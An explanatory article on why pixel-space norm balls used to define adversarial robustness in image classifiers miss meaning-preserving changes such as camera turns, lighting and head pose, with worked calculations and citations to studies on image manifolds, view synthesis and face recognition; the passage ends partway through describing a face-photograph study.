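# Why pixel-space norm balls miss changes of viewpoint and lighting

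## Norm balls and the claim against them

In image recognition, a norm ball is the set of all images whose pixel values lie within a fixed distance of a given image's. Researchers use it to define robustness: a classifier, a program that assigns each image to a category, is robust at an image if it gives the same correct answer for every image in the surrounding ball. This definition became common in the mid-2010s, after researchers found that neural networks with high accuracy on ordinary photographs fail on copies altered too faintly for a person to notice. It is still the usual definition in late 2026. Critics object that distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Turning the camera slightly or moving a lamp can greatly change most of the pixel values without changing the object, while some images inside the ball no longer show what the original showed.

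### Images as points

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each represented by one or more numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey-scale image of height h and width w as a vector of hw numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image needs 3hw numbers, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point in a space with hw or 3hw dimensions, called pixel space. Altering the image moves the point, and the size of the alteration is the distance between the old point and the new one.

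There are several ways to measure that distance. For a difference v = x′ − x with n entries, the L_p norm is

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any entry. L0 is the number of entries that differ. Strictly, it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but researchers group it with the others. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels, so a pixel counts once however many of its three channels changed.

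Take a grey image of four pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7), and three altered versions of it:

| Altered image | Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | one pixel by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9) | all four pixels by 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | one pixel by 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each norm gives the same size to some changes that other norms may measure as different sizes. L2 assigns 0.4 both to the large change in one pixel and to the moderate change in all four. L-infinity assigns 0.2 to the moderate change whether it affects one pixel or the whole image. However, Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, noted that a change confined to the top left pixel looks smaller to people than the same change made everywhere. Carlini and Wagner granted that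 no distance metric matches human judgement perfectly. They used these three because most existing work did.

### The ball as a perturbation set

The norm ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is called the budget. In L-infinity the ball is a box, so each pixel value can move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others. In L2 the budget limits the combined change across all pixels, so one pixel can change a lot if the rest change little. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 allows the second and third images in the table, while an L2 budget of 0.3 allows only the third.

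Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, informally define a perturbation set as the set of examples that count as equivalent to x. A ball around x is one choice of perturbation set, and choosing it means guessing which images are equivalent to x. The definition doesn't involve distance, so all the photographs of one chair from different sides could also form a perturbation set.

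Given a perturbation set, an adversarial example is an altered image in that set that the classifier gets wrong. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write this as three conditions: the classifier labels x correctly, it gives x′ a different label, and the distance from x to x′ is at most ε. None of these conditions refers to what x′ shows, and the distance bound serves as a proxy for that. If an alteration within ε turns a 3 into an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" has still made an error by this definition.

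The same substitution enters training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, y for the correct label of x, S for the allowed changes, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. Projected gradient descent usually does this approximately. It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns the image to the ball if the step took it outside, and repeats. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on the changed images. The label y stays fixed, which is right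 only if no change in S alters the correct label.

### Why researchers adopted it

The early argument for L-infinity was based on the precision of digital images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that these images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should therefore not respond to differences smaller than that. This argument is sound, but it covers only changes below 1/255, and commonly used budgets are four or eight times larger. For those budgets, researchers rely on the looser assumption that a change too small to matter to a viewer does not alter the picture's meaning.

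Most of them presented the ball as a stand-in. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, took the L-infinity ball as a natural candidate, and named better notions of similarity as important future research. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the practical reason that "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception, which is hard to define rigorously, whereas a bound on pixel changes is easy to write down. The ball is also easy to compute with, since an algorithm can return an image to an L-infinity ball by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), whose *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* is the source of the phrase "pixel norm-balls", concede that the problem is simple and well posed, and that working on it requires no knowledge of how light and objects produce an image.

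Benchmarks rely on the same assumption. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It took its perturbation budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the perturbation set. Someone still has to judge whether a budget meets that condition. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, keeps the customary 8/255 for most of its datasets but cuts the budget to 3/255 for grey-scale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing the true label by accident.

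### A reference image and two budgets

All the calculations below use one reference image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels and values from 0 to 1. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The two budgets are 4/255 (about 0.0157) in L-infinity and 3 in L2.

The L2 distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is √150,528, or about 388, so a budget of 3 is less than one per cent of that. It is enough to change every number by about 0.0077, roughly 2/255, or to turn just three pixels from black to white. The L-infinity budget rules out the three-pixel change, since no number may move by more than 4/255. But it allows all 150,528 numbers to move by that much at once, an L2 distance of about 6.1, so neither ball contains the other.

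The L-infinity budget is the standard one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. RobustBench sets it at 4/255 for ImageNet, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard at that budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four strong classifiers, all trained at 4/255 on inputs of exactly the reference size. The four classified 71.0 to 79.7 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, reduced their accuracy to between 42.2 and 62.3 per cent at the same budget, so they were far from fully robust even inside the ball.

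The L2 budget is less settled. Bunzel lists no L2 track for ImageNet. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained models with a budget of 3 and called them highly robust. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, still used 3 as their largest budget, with 0.25 as the smallest for robust models. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested at 2. A budget of 3 is therefore fairly generous, which makes the ball more likely to have room for a change of camera or lighting, but also more likely to include images whose meaning has changed.

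L2 budgets also depend on image size. RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 colour images contain only 3,072 numbers each. Spread evenly, this budget lets each number change by about 2.3/255, much the same as the six times larger budget of 3 allows on the reference image.

### Two claims

The complaint that norm balls do not match meaning contains two claims that need different evidence. Sharif and colleagues separated them using the logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient".

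- **Closeness is not necessary.** Two images can mean the same and lie far apart in pixel space. Changes of viewpoint and lighting are the main evidence.
- **Closeness is not sufficient.** Two images can lie within the budget of each other and differ in meaning.

Sharif and colleagues could support the claim about necessity with earlier work on small rotations and shifts. In two examples, altered CIFAR-10-sized photographs of a dog and a horse still looked like a dog and a horse, but a network classified them as a cat and a truck. The altered images differed from the originals by at least 15.83 in L2 and 0.87 in L-infinity, about 32 and 28 times the usual limits for images of that size. The claim about sufficiency was their own, and they supported it with online studies in which people misidentified images within the usual distances of the originals.

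If closeness in pixel space is not necessary for two images to share a label, the ball leaves out changes that a classifier should withstand. Adversarial training then does not prepare the network for those changes, and tests inside the ball will not reveal the weakness. If closeness is not sufficient, the ball includes images whose correct label differs from the original's, and adversarial training teaches the network to keep giving them the original label.

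Changing the budget, which sets the ball's radius, eases one problem but worsens the other, because a larger ball includes more of both the harmless and the harmful changes. A radius works for a given image only if every change that keeps the meaning is smaller, under the chosen norm, than every change that alters it. If even one small camera movement is larger than one meaning-altering edit, no radius works for that image under that norm.

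Defenders of the norm ball answer the claim about necessity by saying that they never meant the ball to cover everything. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small L_p changes as "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Sharif and colleagues apply the same terms to something else. Croce and colleagues mean that a robust classifier must pass at least this test and should pass others as well. On that reading, a ball that leaves out changes of viewpoint is incomplete, and the remedy is to add more tests. This reply does not address the claim about sufficiency. If some images in the ball deserve a different label, a classifier that labels everything correctly will fail the test at those images, so passing should no longer be required.

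Liu and colleagues also argue that pixel values measure light that has interacted with the surfaces in a scene, so an arbitrary small change to those values doesn't correspond to any change in front of the camera. They instead bound changes in the lighting and the object's shape.

### Meaning depends on the task

Sharif and colleagues wrote about perceptual similarity, whether two images look alike to a person. Sameness of meaning is a looser relation. If a head turns between two photographs, the images look different but still show the same head. For a classifier, a change preserves meaning if it leaves the correct answer to the task unchanged. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) accounts for this by defining an "oracle" label, the one a person would probably assign to the altered image, which can differ from the original image's label.

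Whether a turn of the head should change a system's output depends on the task. A system that identifies people should return the same name for a frontal view and a view turned by 20 degrees. A system that estimates pose, say to check whether a driver is watching the road, should return different angles for the two views. The distance between the photographs in pixel space is the same for both tasks, although the turn changes the correct answer only for the second.

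Very small changes can also carry meaning. Salman and colleagues describe an artificial task with two classes in which one pixel has the value 0 for the first class and δ for the second, and every other pixel is 0. An ordinary model can learn to separate the classes perfectly however small δ is. A model trained to ignore all changes up to a budget larger than δ learns to ignore the only difference between the classes. They offered this as a possible explanation for why the best training budget varied when they reused ImageNet models on other datasets. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets, perhaps because those required finer distinctions.

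A norm ball is defined by an image, a norm and a budget. A researcher can adjust the budget to suit the task, as *SORA* does for tissue images, but this only grows or shrinks the ball in every direction. The ball still cannot include a turn of the head for the identification system while excluding an equally large change that makes one person's face into another's.

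## How a small change in camera angle becomes a large pixel difference

Each pixel records the light arriving from one direction. When the camera turns, every pixel records light from a slightly different direction, and its value changes sharply if that direction leads to a brighter or darker surface. The size of the change depends mostly on the contrast in the scene, so a very small turn can cause a large change. Trigonometry shows how small a turn can move the reference image outside each norm ball.

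### From an angle to a shift

A pinhole camera is an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point. Measure a scene point's position from there, with X to the right, Y upwards and Z straight ahead. Its image lands at

x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z

where x and y are distances from the image centre and f is the focal length, all in pixels. For a camera in any position, Zuo and Deng (2022), in *View Synthesis with Sculpted Neural Points*, write the projection as [K(RP + T)]↓. P is the scene point, the rotation R and translation T express it in the camera's own coordinates, and K converts the result to pixels. The arrow stands for dividing the first two coordinates by the third, which is the depth.

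The ratio X/Z is the tangent of the angle φ between the point and the camera's line of sight, so the point lands at x = f tan φ. If the camera turns sideways by an angle α, the point moves to f tan(φ + α). At the image centre φ is zero, so the shift is f tan α.

Suppose the reference image is 224 pixels wide and covers a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees. Its left and right borders are 112 pixels from the centre and 25 degrees off the line of sight, so the focal length f is 112/tan 25° ≈ 240 pixels. Turning the camera by 1 degree shifts the centre of the picture by 240 × tan 1° ≈ 4.2 pixels and the parts near the left and right borders by about 5.1. A longer lens makes the shift larger. With a field of view of 10 degrees, f is about 1,280 pixels and the same turn shifts the centre by 22 pixels.

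### The cost of moving one edge

Suppose a vertical edge 100 pixels tall lies at the centre of the reference image. All three channels have the value 0.25 on its left and 0.75 on its right, a contrast of 0.5. If the camera turns 1 degree to the right, the edge moves 4.19 pixels to the left. A strip 4.19 pixels wide and 100 tall goes from 0.25 to 0.75, and nothing else changes.

The strip contains 100 × 4.19 × 3 ≈ 1,258 numbers, less than one per cent of the image, and each changes by 0.5. The L-infinity change is 0.5, about 32 times the budget of 4/255. The L2 change is 0.5 × √1,258 ≈ 17.7, almost six times the budget of 3.

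This calculation assumes a perfectly sharp edge between uniform areas, a still scene, constant exposure, and a lens that adds no blur or distortion. It also assumes that the strip of new scenery entering at one border matches what it replaces. To get 17.7, it also counts a partly covered pixel as a fraction of a fully changed one. A real sensor averages the light over each pixel, which lowers the L2 change to between 16.7 and 17.4, depending on where in its pixel the edge starts.

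Averaging matters more for very small turns. If the edge moves by a fraction d of a pixel and stays within one column, the values in that column change by 0.5d. The L-infinity change reaches 4/255 at d = 0.031, a turn of about 0.0075 degrees. The column holds 300 numbers, so the L2 change is 0.5d × √300. It reaches 3 at d = 0.35, a turn of about 0.08 degrees. If the edge crosses from one column into the next, the change is split between them, and the turns needed to reach these values rise to at most 0.015 and 0.12 degrees.

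If a camera is aimed at a wall ten metres away, turning it by 0.0075 degrees moves the point of aim by 1.3 millimetres, and turning it by 0.08 degrees moves the point by about 14 millimetres. Someone holding the camera by hand would struggle to keep it that steady between two exposures.

Most photographs contain many such edges. The squared changes add up, so four separate edges like this one give an L2 change of about 35 for the same turn. The L-infinity change stays at 0.5, the contrast of the strongest edge. Only a scene with almost no contrast, such as a bare, evenly lit wall, would stay inside both balls after a 1-degree turn.

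### The same edge at lower resolution

The angles also depend on how many pixels span the camera's field of view. If a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels wide, covers the same 50 degrees, the focal length falls to 34 pixels and the edge is 14.3 pixels tall. A 1-degree turn then moves the edge by 0.6 pixels. The table compares the two image sizes, using the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for the smaller image, and assuming that its edge stays within one column.

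| | 224 pixels wide | 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Shift for a 1-degree turn | 4.2 pixels | 0.60 pixels |
| L-infinity change | 0.5 (32 times the budget) | 0.30 (9.5 times) |
| L2 change | 17.7 (5.9 times the budget) | 1.96 (3.9 times) |
| Turn that uses up the L-infinity budget | 0.0075 degrees | 0.10 degrees |
| Turn that uses up the L2 budget | 0.08 degrees | 0.26 degrees |

Part of the difference in the L-infinity rows comes from the larger budget for CIFAR-10. With a budget of 4/255 for both sizes, the small image would allow a turn of 0.052 degrees, seven times as much as the large one, because it is one-seventh as wide. For the same scene and budget, a higher resolution therefore shrinks the range of camera angles that an L-infinity ball covers.

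The L2 change, by contrast, grows in proportion to the image's width once the shift exceeds about a pixel. The L2 distance from an all-black image to an all-white one grows at the same rate. If the budget did too, the ratio for a 1-degree turn would hardly depend on resolution. The smaller image does slightly better than this in the table because its edge moves by less than a pixel, and averaging within the pixel reduces the L2 change.

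### The square-root law

Doubling the turn from 1 degree to 2 doubles the width of the changed strip, but the L2 change grows only from 17.7 to 25.1. For this edge, the L2 change is 0.5 × √(300s), where s is the shift in pixels. Because it grows with the square root of the shift, it increases fastest when the camera has barely moved.

Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (2005), gave the general rule. They considered images that depend on a few scene parameters, the physical quantities that produce an image, such as an object's position or a camera's direction. If the images have sharp edges and changing the parameters moves those edges, then for nearby settings θ and θ′

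distance between the images ≥ c × √‖θ − θ′‖

where the distance is L2 and c is a positive constant. For the detailed computation they refer to Donoho and Grimes, in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, who studied families such as a black disk placed at different points on a white background.

The disk shows where the square root comes from. *High-Resolution Navigation on Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, a shorter companion paper by Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, gives the L2 distance between two shifted disks as the square root of the area that belongs to one disk but not the other. For a disk of radius 1 and a small shift ρ, that area consists of two thin crescents on opposite sides and totals about 4ρ, so the distance is about 2√ρ.

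As the scene parameters vary, the images form a set in pixel space called the image manifold. A camera has six parameters, three for direction and three for position, so the views of a fixed scene form a six-dimensional set, however many dimensions pixel space has. A small enough piece of a smooth curve or surface looks flat, and the tangent is the flat piece that fits it best. Wakin and colleagues showed that image manifolds with moving sharp edges have no tangent anywhere. If a parameter changes by a small amount h, the image moves by at least c√h, for some positive constant c. The distance moved per unit of parameter change is therefore at least c/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. Describing the camera's position with different parameters would not give the manifold a tangent.

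Across three evenly spaced views, the edge moves by s pixels and then by another s. The first move changes one strip of the image, and the second changes the strip next to it. No pixel changes in both, so the two moves are at right angles in pixel space. Making s smaller narrows the strips, but they still don't overlap, so the path through pixel space keeps turning in new directions at every scale.

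Wakin and colleagues measured this turning for the disk by fitting flat approximations to the manifold at different scales and comparing their directions. Going from a scale of 1/4 to 1/8 turned the approximation by about 30 degrees. For a related method based on blurring, they proved that the turn from each halving of the scale approaches 26.6 degrees as the scale shrinks. Since the angle doesn't approach zero, the approximations don't converge to a tangent.

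Because L2 distance grows with the square root of the shift, the range of camera angles inside a norm ball is proportional to the square of its budget. For the ideal edge, halving the L2 budget from 3 to 1.5 reduces the shift it covers from 0.12 pixels to 0.03.

### What pixels and blur change

The square-root law applies to images with unlimited detail, but digital images are made of pixels. Wakin and colleagues note that the twisting in a pixelated image continues down to the finest scale but cannot go on forever. In the edge example, the square-root law likewise stops applying below one pixel, where the L2 change is 8.66 times the shift in pixels. Above one pixel, the change is 8.66 times the square root of the shift, though only approximately when the edge covers part of a pixel. The two formulas meet at a shift of one pixel, which corresponds to a turn of 0.24 degrees. An L2 budget of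 3 therefore allows a shift of 0.35 pixels, almost three times the 0.12 pixels that the square-root formula would give.

The pixel values of a digital image have a local slope with respect to camera angle, so a linear approximation works for turns that shift the image by well under a pixel. But the slope is very steep, and the approximation is useful only over a small fraction of a degree.

Blur also removes the sharp corner in the law. If a lens or a filter spreads each edge over several pixels, the values change gradually as the edge passes, and Wakin and colleagues showed that the manifold of blurred images is smooth. The usual calculus-based method needs a tangent, which sharp images don't provide, so they used blurred images to find the position of a disk in a 256 by 256 image. Their starting guess was off by about 39 pixels in one direction and 49 in the other. They corrected it by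 comparing heavily blurred versions of the images, then repeated this three times with less blur. The final error was below a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

Real photographs always have some blur, which reduces the pixel difference. If a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel softens the edge in the reference image, a 1-degree turn gives an L2 change of about 15.2 instead of 17.7 and an L-infinity change of about 0.48 instead of 0.5. The turns that reach the two budgets rise to roughly 0.16 and 0.019 degrees, which are two to three times larger than before but still tiny. Blur changes the result substantially only when it spreads edges over a distance comparable with the shift, and that much blur also removes much of the fine detail.

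### Why the distance stops growing

The root law describes small movements. Over larger ones, the L2 distance often stops growing. In the companion paper's formula for the disk, the distance depends on the area that the disk and its shifted copy do not share. Once the shift exceeds the disk's diameter, the two no longer overlap, so shifting further does not increase the distance.

A narrow bar in the reference image, 10 pixels wide and 100 tall with a contrast of 0.5 against its background, behaves the same way. As the camera turns, one strip of pixels changes at the front of the bar and another at the back. The L2 change is about 25 after 1 degree. It reaches about 38.7 after 2.4 degrees, when the bar has moved by its full width, and is still 38.7 after 10 degrees, when the bar has moved 42 pixels. The L-infinity change stops growing much earlier, once the bar has moved about one pixel.

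Once the features in an image no longer overlap their old positions, the pixel distance gives no information about how far the camera has turned. This happens sooner in scenes with finer detail, because small features stop overlapping after a small shift. With regular stripes, the distance can even fall again, because a shift by the combined width of one light and one dark stripe lines up light with light and dark with dark.

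In *Go with the Flow*, Sankaranarayanan, Hegde and colleagues plotted the brightness of three pixels as a textured object turned about a fixed axis, and each curve jumped erratically. They also plotted the optical flow at the same pixels, which is how far and in what direction each visible point had moved, and those curves were smooth. The object's movement is simple, and becomes complicated only when it is recorded as brightness at fixed places in the image.

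They also tried to produce an intermediate view by blending the pixel values of neighbouring views, which amounts to moving in a straight line through pixel space. The result had blurred edges and looked like two photographs fading into each other. When they interpolated the optical flow instead, the new view was sharp.

A norm ball contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If a ball around the reference image is large enough to include the view from a camera turned by 1 degree, it also includes every blend of the two images, such as a half-and-half double exposure. The real views from cameras turned by 0.3 or 0.5 degrees do not lie on the line between those two images.

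### Turning the camera and moving it

So far the camera has turned without changing its position. This is the simplest case, because near and far objects in the same direction shift by the same number of pixels. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues write a visible point as its depth λ multiplied by its direction. λ multiplies all three coordinates both before and after the turn, so it cancels when the formula divides by depth. Apart from the strips at the borders, a program could compute the second photograph from the first by moving pixels.

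If the camera also changes position, the translation T is no longer zero and the depth does not cancel. Moving the camera sideways by a distance b shifts a point at depth Z by fb/Z pixels, so near points move further in the image than distant ones, an effect called parallax.

A box's centre is one metre from the camera, and a wall is two metres behind that centre. If the camera moves 1.75 centimetres to the side without turning, the centre of the box shifts by 4.2 pixels in the reference image and the wall shifts by 1.4. If the camera also turns by 1 degree to keep the box in the middle of the picture, the combined movement amounts to walking one degree around the box. The shifts from moving and turning cancel at the centre of the box, but the wall shifts by 2.8 pixels one way, and a point on the box 10 centimetres nearer the camera shifts by 0.47 pixels the other way.

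Walking around an object therefore shifts the object's details in the image less than turning the camera on the spot does, but it still takes the image out of both balls. An edge of contrast 0.5 that moves by 0.47 pixels within a column changes the pixel values in that column by 0.23, about 15 times the L-infinity budget. If the edge is 100 pixels tall, the L2 change is 4.0, which exceeds the budget of 3 even without counting the change in the background.

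Moving around an object also reveals some surfaces and hides others, and rearranging the pixels of the first photograph cannot reproduce the newly visible ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proved that optical flow varies smoothly with the camera's position and direction, but only for scenes where nothing blocks anything else, and they acknowledged that many practical scenes don't meet this condition.

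Wakin and colleagues studied the effect with a cube seen exactly face-on, whose front differs in colour from its sides. They used a parallel projection, in which an object's size in the image does not depend on its distance. Rolling the cube, so that its face spins like a wheel, changes the image in much the same way in either direction, but the effect of pitching or turning it depends on the direction. Tipping the cube forwards moves two edges at the bottom of its image and one at the top, while tipping it backwards moves two at the top and one at the bottom.

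The image manifold therefore has a sharp bend at the face-on view of the cube, and blurring does not remove it. A cube can rotate in three independent ways, but Wakin and colleagues needed five directions in pixel space to describe small rotations from this view. They needed four when two faces were visible and three when three faces were visible. They found a similar bend when an object starts to leave the frame, which can happen even when the camera only rotates. For a square sliding out of the picture, the direction of change turns abruptly by 45 degrees when the square's leading edge reaches the border.

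The cube also shows that an image can leave the norm ball when very little new surface becomes visible. Suppose the reference image contains a cube 100 pixels wide, with a value of 0.75 on its front, 0.5 on its sides and 0.25 on the background. If the cube turns by 1 degree about its vertical axis, the front face shifts sideways by 0.87 pixels and a strip of the side 1.75 pixels wide appears. If the cube's outline starts on pixel boundaries, the largest change in any pixel value is 0.44, about 28 times the L-infinity budget, and the L2 change is about 9.3, three times the budget. The background does not move, and a casual viewer would still see the same cube from the front.

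### A test with camera noise

Zuo and Deng ran into this problem when they evaluated programs that create new views of a scene from existing photographs. Researchers usually score such a program by comparing its image with a real photo taken from the same camera position. If the program's camera is slightly off, the image can look right and still score badly.

The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so it rises as L2 distance falls. An L2 budget of 3 on the reference image corresponds to a PSNR of 42.2 dB. Zuo and Deng also used SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS is a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network, and is lower for more similar images.

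In one demonstration, an image shifted by a single pixel looked much closer to the original than a copy faded towards grey did. But the faded copy scored as more similar on both PSNR (7.54 against 7.17) and SSIM (0.237 against 0.095). The shifted image scored as more similar on LPIPS, where lower is closer (0.242 against 0.401). A PSNR of 7.17 means that pixel values typically changed by about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this image had extreme contrast between neighbouring pixels. A one-pixel shift would change the pixel values of an ordinary photograph less.

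The larger test used computer-generated scenes at 800 by 800 pixels, for which the exact camera positions are known. Zuo and Deng added random noise to the camera's rotation and rendered the scenes with their own method, Sculpted Neural Points, and with NeRF, which represents a scene as a neural network. For comparison, they included renderings without camera noise from NPBG, an older method that produces visibly worse images.

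| Program | Camera noise | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF | no | 31.01 | 0.947 | 0.081 |
| NeRF | yes | 24.21 | 0.887 | 0.089 |
| Sculpted Neural Points | no | 27.47 | 0.939 | 0.067 |
| Sculpted Neural Points | yes | 22.70 | 0.876 | 0.088 |
| NPBG | no | 24.56 | 0.923 | 0.109 |

With noise, the two better programs, NeRF and Sculpted Neural Points, both fell below NPBG on PSNR and SSIM. NeRF's PSNR dropped by 6.8 decibels, which means its mean squared error became almost five times as large. The error for Sculpted Neural Points became three times as large. Both programs still scored better than NPBG on LPIPS. Zuo and Deng call LPIPS stable under the noise, which is fair for NeRF, whose score rose by a tenth, but less so for their own program, Sculpted Neural Points, whose score rose by almost a third.

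The size of the noise is less clear. Zuo and Deng describe it as almost imperceptible and write it as N(0, 0.01I). In standard notation 0.01 would be the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, about each axis. For a camera turning on the spot with a 50-degree field of view, that would shift an 800-pixel image by about 86 pixels, an obvious change. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the turn is 0.57 degrees and the shift about 9 pixels. The shift would be smaller still if they changed R in the projection formula and left T alone, because the camera would then orbit the origin of the scene instead of turning on the spot. The small changes in LPIPS make the 5.7-degree reading unlikely. The test is good evidence that pixel distance and visual quality can diverge under camera errors, but it doesn't provide a reliable figure for the pixel change per degree.

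Zuo and Deng also found that blurring could improve the pixel score. They slightly blurred their own output on real photographs with imperfect camera positions, which made it look worse. PSNR rose in two of the three examples they show, from 18.56 to 19.23 and from 16.34 to 16.74, and fell in the third, from 20.40 to 20.05. A misplaced sharp edge produces a large error in a few pixels, and softening the edge reduces that error.

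Trevithick, Chan and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis*, that small errors in the estimated camera position misaligned their images enough to make PSNR and SSIM unreliable, while LPIPS changed little. For some comparisons, they used facial landmarks to align the two images before computing any score. Even so, their program scored slightly worse than a competitor on SSIM, at 0.660 against 0.672, and clearly better on LPIPS, at 0.269 against 0.324. They attributed the lower SSIM partly to the remaining misalignment and partly to the competitor's method, which adjusts itself to match the pixels of the same image used for scoring.

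## The same face from another angle

People recognise a face from many angles, even though its image changes when the head turns. The parts of a face lie at different depths, so even a small turn moves them by different amounts in the image. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face turned 5 degrees to the left, a small change that can greatly alter the pixels. A rough model of a head gives an estimate of how much they change. For larger turns, a controlled study from the 1990s compared the pixel difference between two views of one person with the pixel difference between two people.

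### A head turned by 5 degrees

Suppose a head 15 centimetres wide spans 150 pixels of the reference image, so that one centimetre covers 10 pixels. The head turns about a vertical axis midway between the ears, and the tip of the nose is 10 centimetres in front of that axis. Let X be a point's distance to the right of the axis in the picture, and Z its distance in front of the axis. If the head turns by an angle θ towards the right of the picture, the point's new horizontal position is

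X′ = X cos θ + Z sin θ

This assumes that the camera is far enough away for the nearer parts of the face not to look larger.

The nose tip starts at X = 0 and Z = 10, so a 5-degree turn moves it 10 sin 5° ≈ 0.87 centimetres, or 8.7 pixels. The ears are at X = ±7.5 and Z = 0, and each moves 7.5 × (1 − cos 5°) ≈ 0.03 centimetres, or 0.3 pixels, towards the middle of the picture. For small turns, the nose moves in proportion to the angle and the ears in proportion to its square. A 1-degree turn moves the nose tip 1.7 pixels but each ear only about a hundredth of a pixel.

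Face recognition programs usually align photographs before comparing them, by shifting, rotating and scaling each one so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in roughly standard places, but this cannot undo the turn. The nose moves 8.7 pixels to the right while one ear moves 0.3 pixels to the left, so any sideways shift of the whole picture leaves at least one of them 4.5 pixels or more out of place. Stretching the picture as well reduces that only to about 4.4 pixels. The table shows what happens if a program lines up the eyes, assuming their outer corners are 4.5 centimetres to either side of the axis and 7 centimetres in front of it. Movements are in pixels, with positive numbers to the right.

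| Part of the head | Movement in a 5-degree turn | After lining up the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Nose tip | +8.7 | +2.6 |
| Outer corner of the left eye in the picture | +6.3 | +0.2 |
| Outer corner of the right eye in the picture | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| Left ear in the picture | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Right ear in the picture | −0.3 | −6.4 |

Before alignment, much of the pixel change comes from the features of the face. Suppose each iris is a disk 12 pixels across and darker than its surroundings by 0.3 in every channel. If both irises move by 6 pixels, the L2 change from them alone is about 8.6, almost three times the budget of 3. (Eyelids cover part of a real iris, which would lower this somewhat.)

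Lining up the eyes removes nearly all of that change but moves the outline of the head by about 6 pixels against the background. If the head and the background differ by 0.3 along 100 pixels of outline on each side, the L2 change is about 18, six times the budget. In this example, alignment makes the total pixel difference larger. A tight crop without the outline would help, but the nose would still be 2.6 pixels out of place. Under the L-infinity budget of 4/255, an edge with a contrast of 0.3 can move only about a twentieth of a pixel.

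The calculation leaves out lighting. When a person turns their head in a room, the lamps stay where they are, so the shading on the face changes too. If the camera moves around the person instead, the shading stays much the same but the background shifts.

### Two views of one man, or two men

A large enough budget would include the turned face, but it might also include photographs of other people. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, compared the difference between views of one face with the difference between people. They photographed 25 men, none with glasses, a beard or a moustache. A robot arm held the camera about 110 centimetres from the face, and fixed lamps lit the scene. Before taking the frontal pictures, they aligned the midline of each man's face, the outer corners of his eyes and the bottom of his nose with the same reference lines.

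The standard photograph showed the man from the front, lit from the left, with a neutral expression. Four others each changed one thing:

- The light came from the right.
- The camera was 34 degrees to the side.
- The man smiled.
- The man closed his eyes and opened his mouth, which they called a "drastic" expression.

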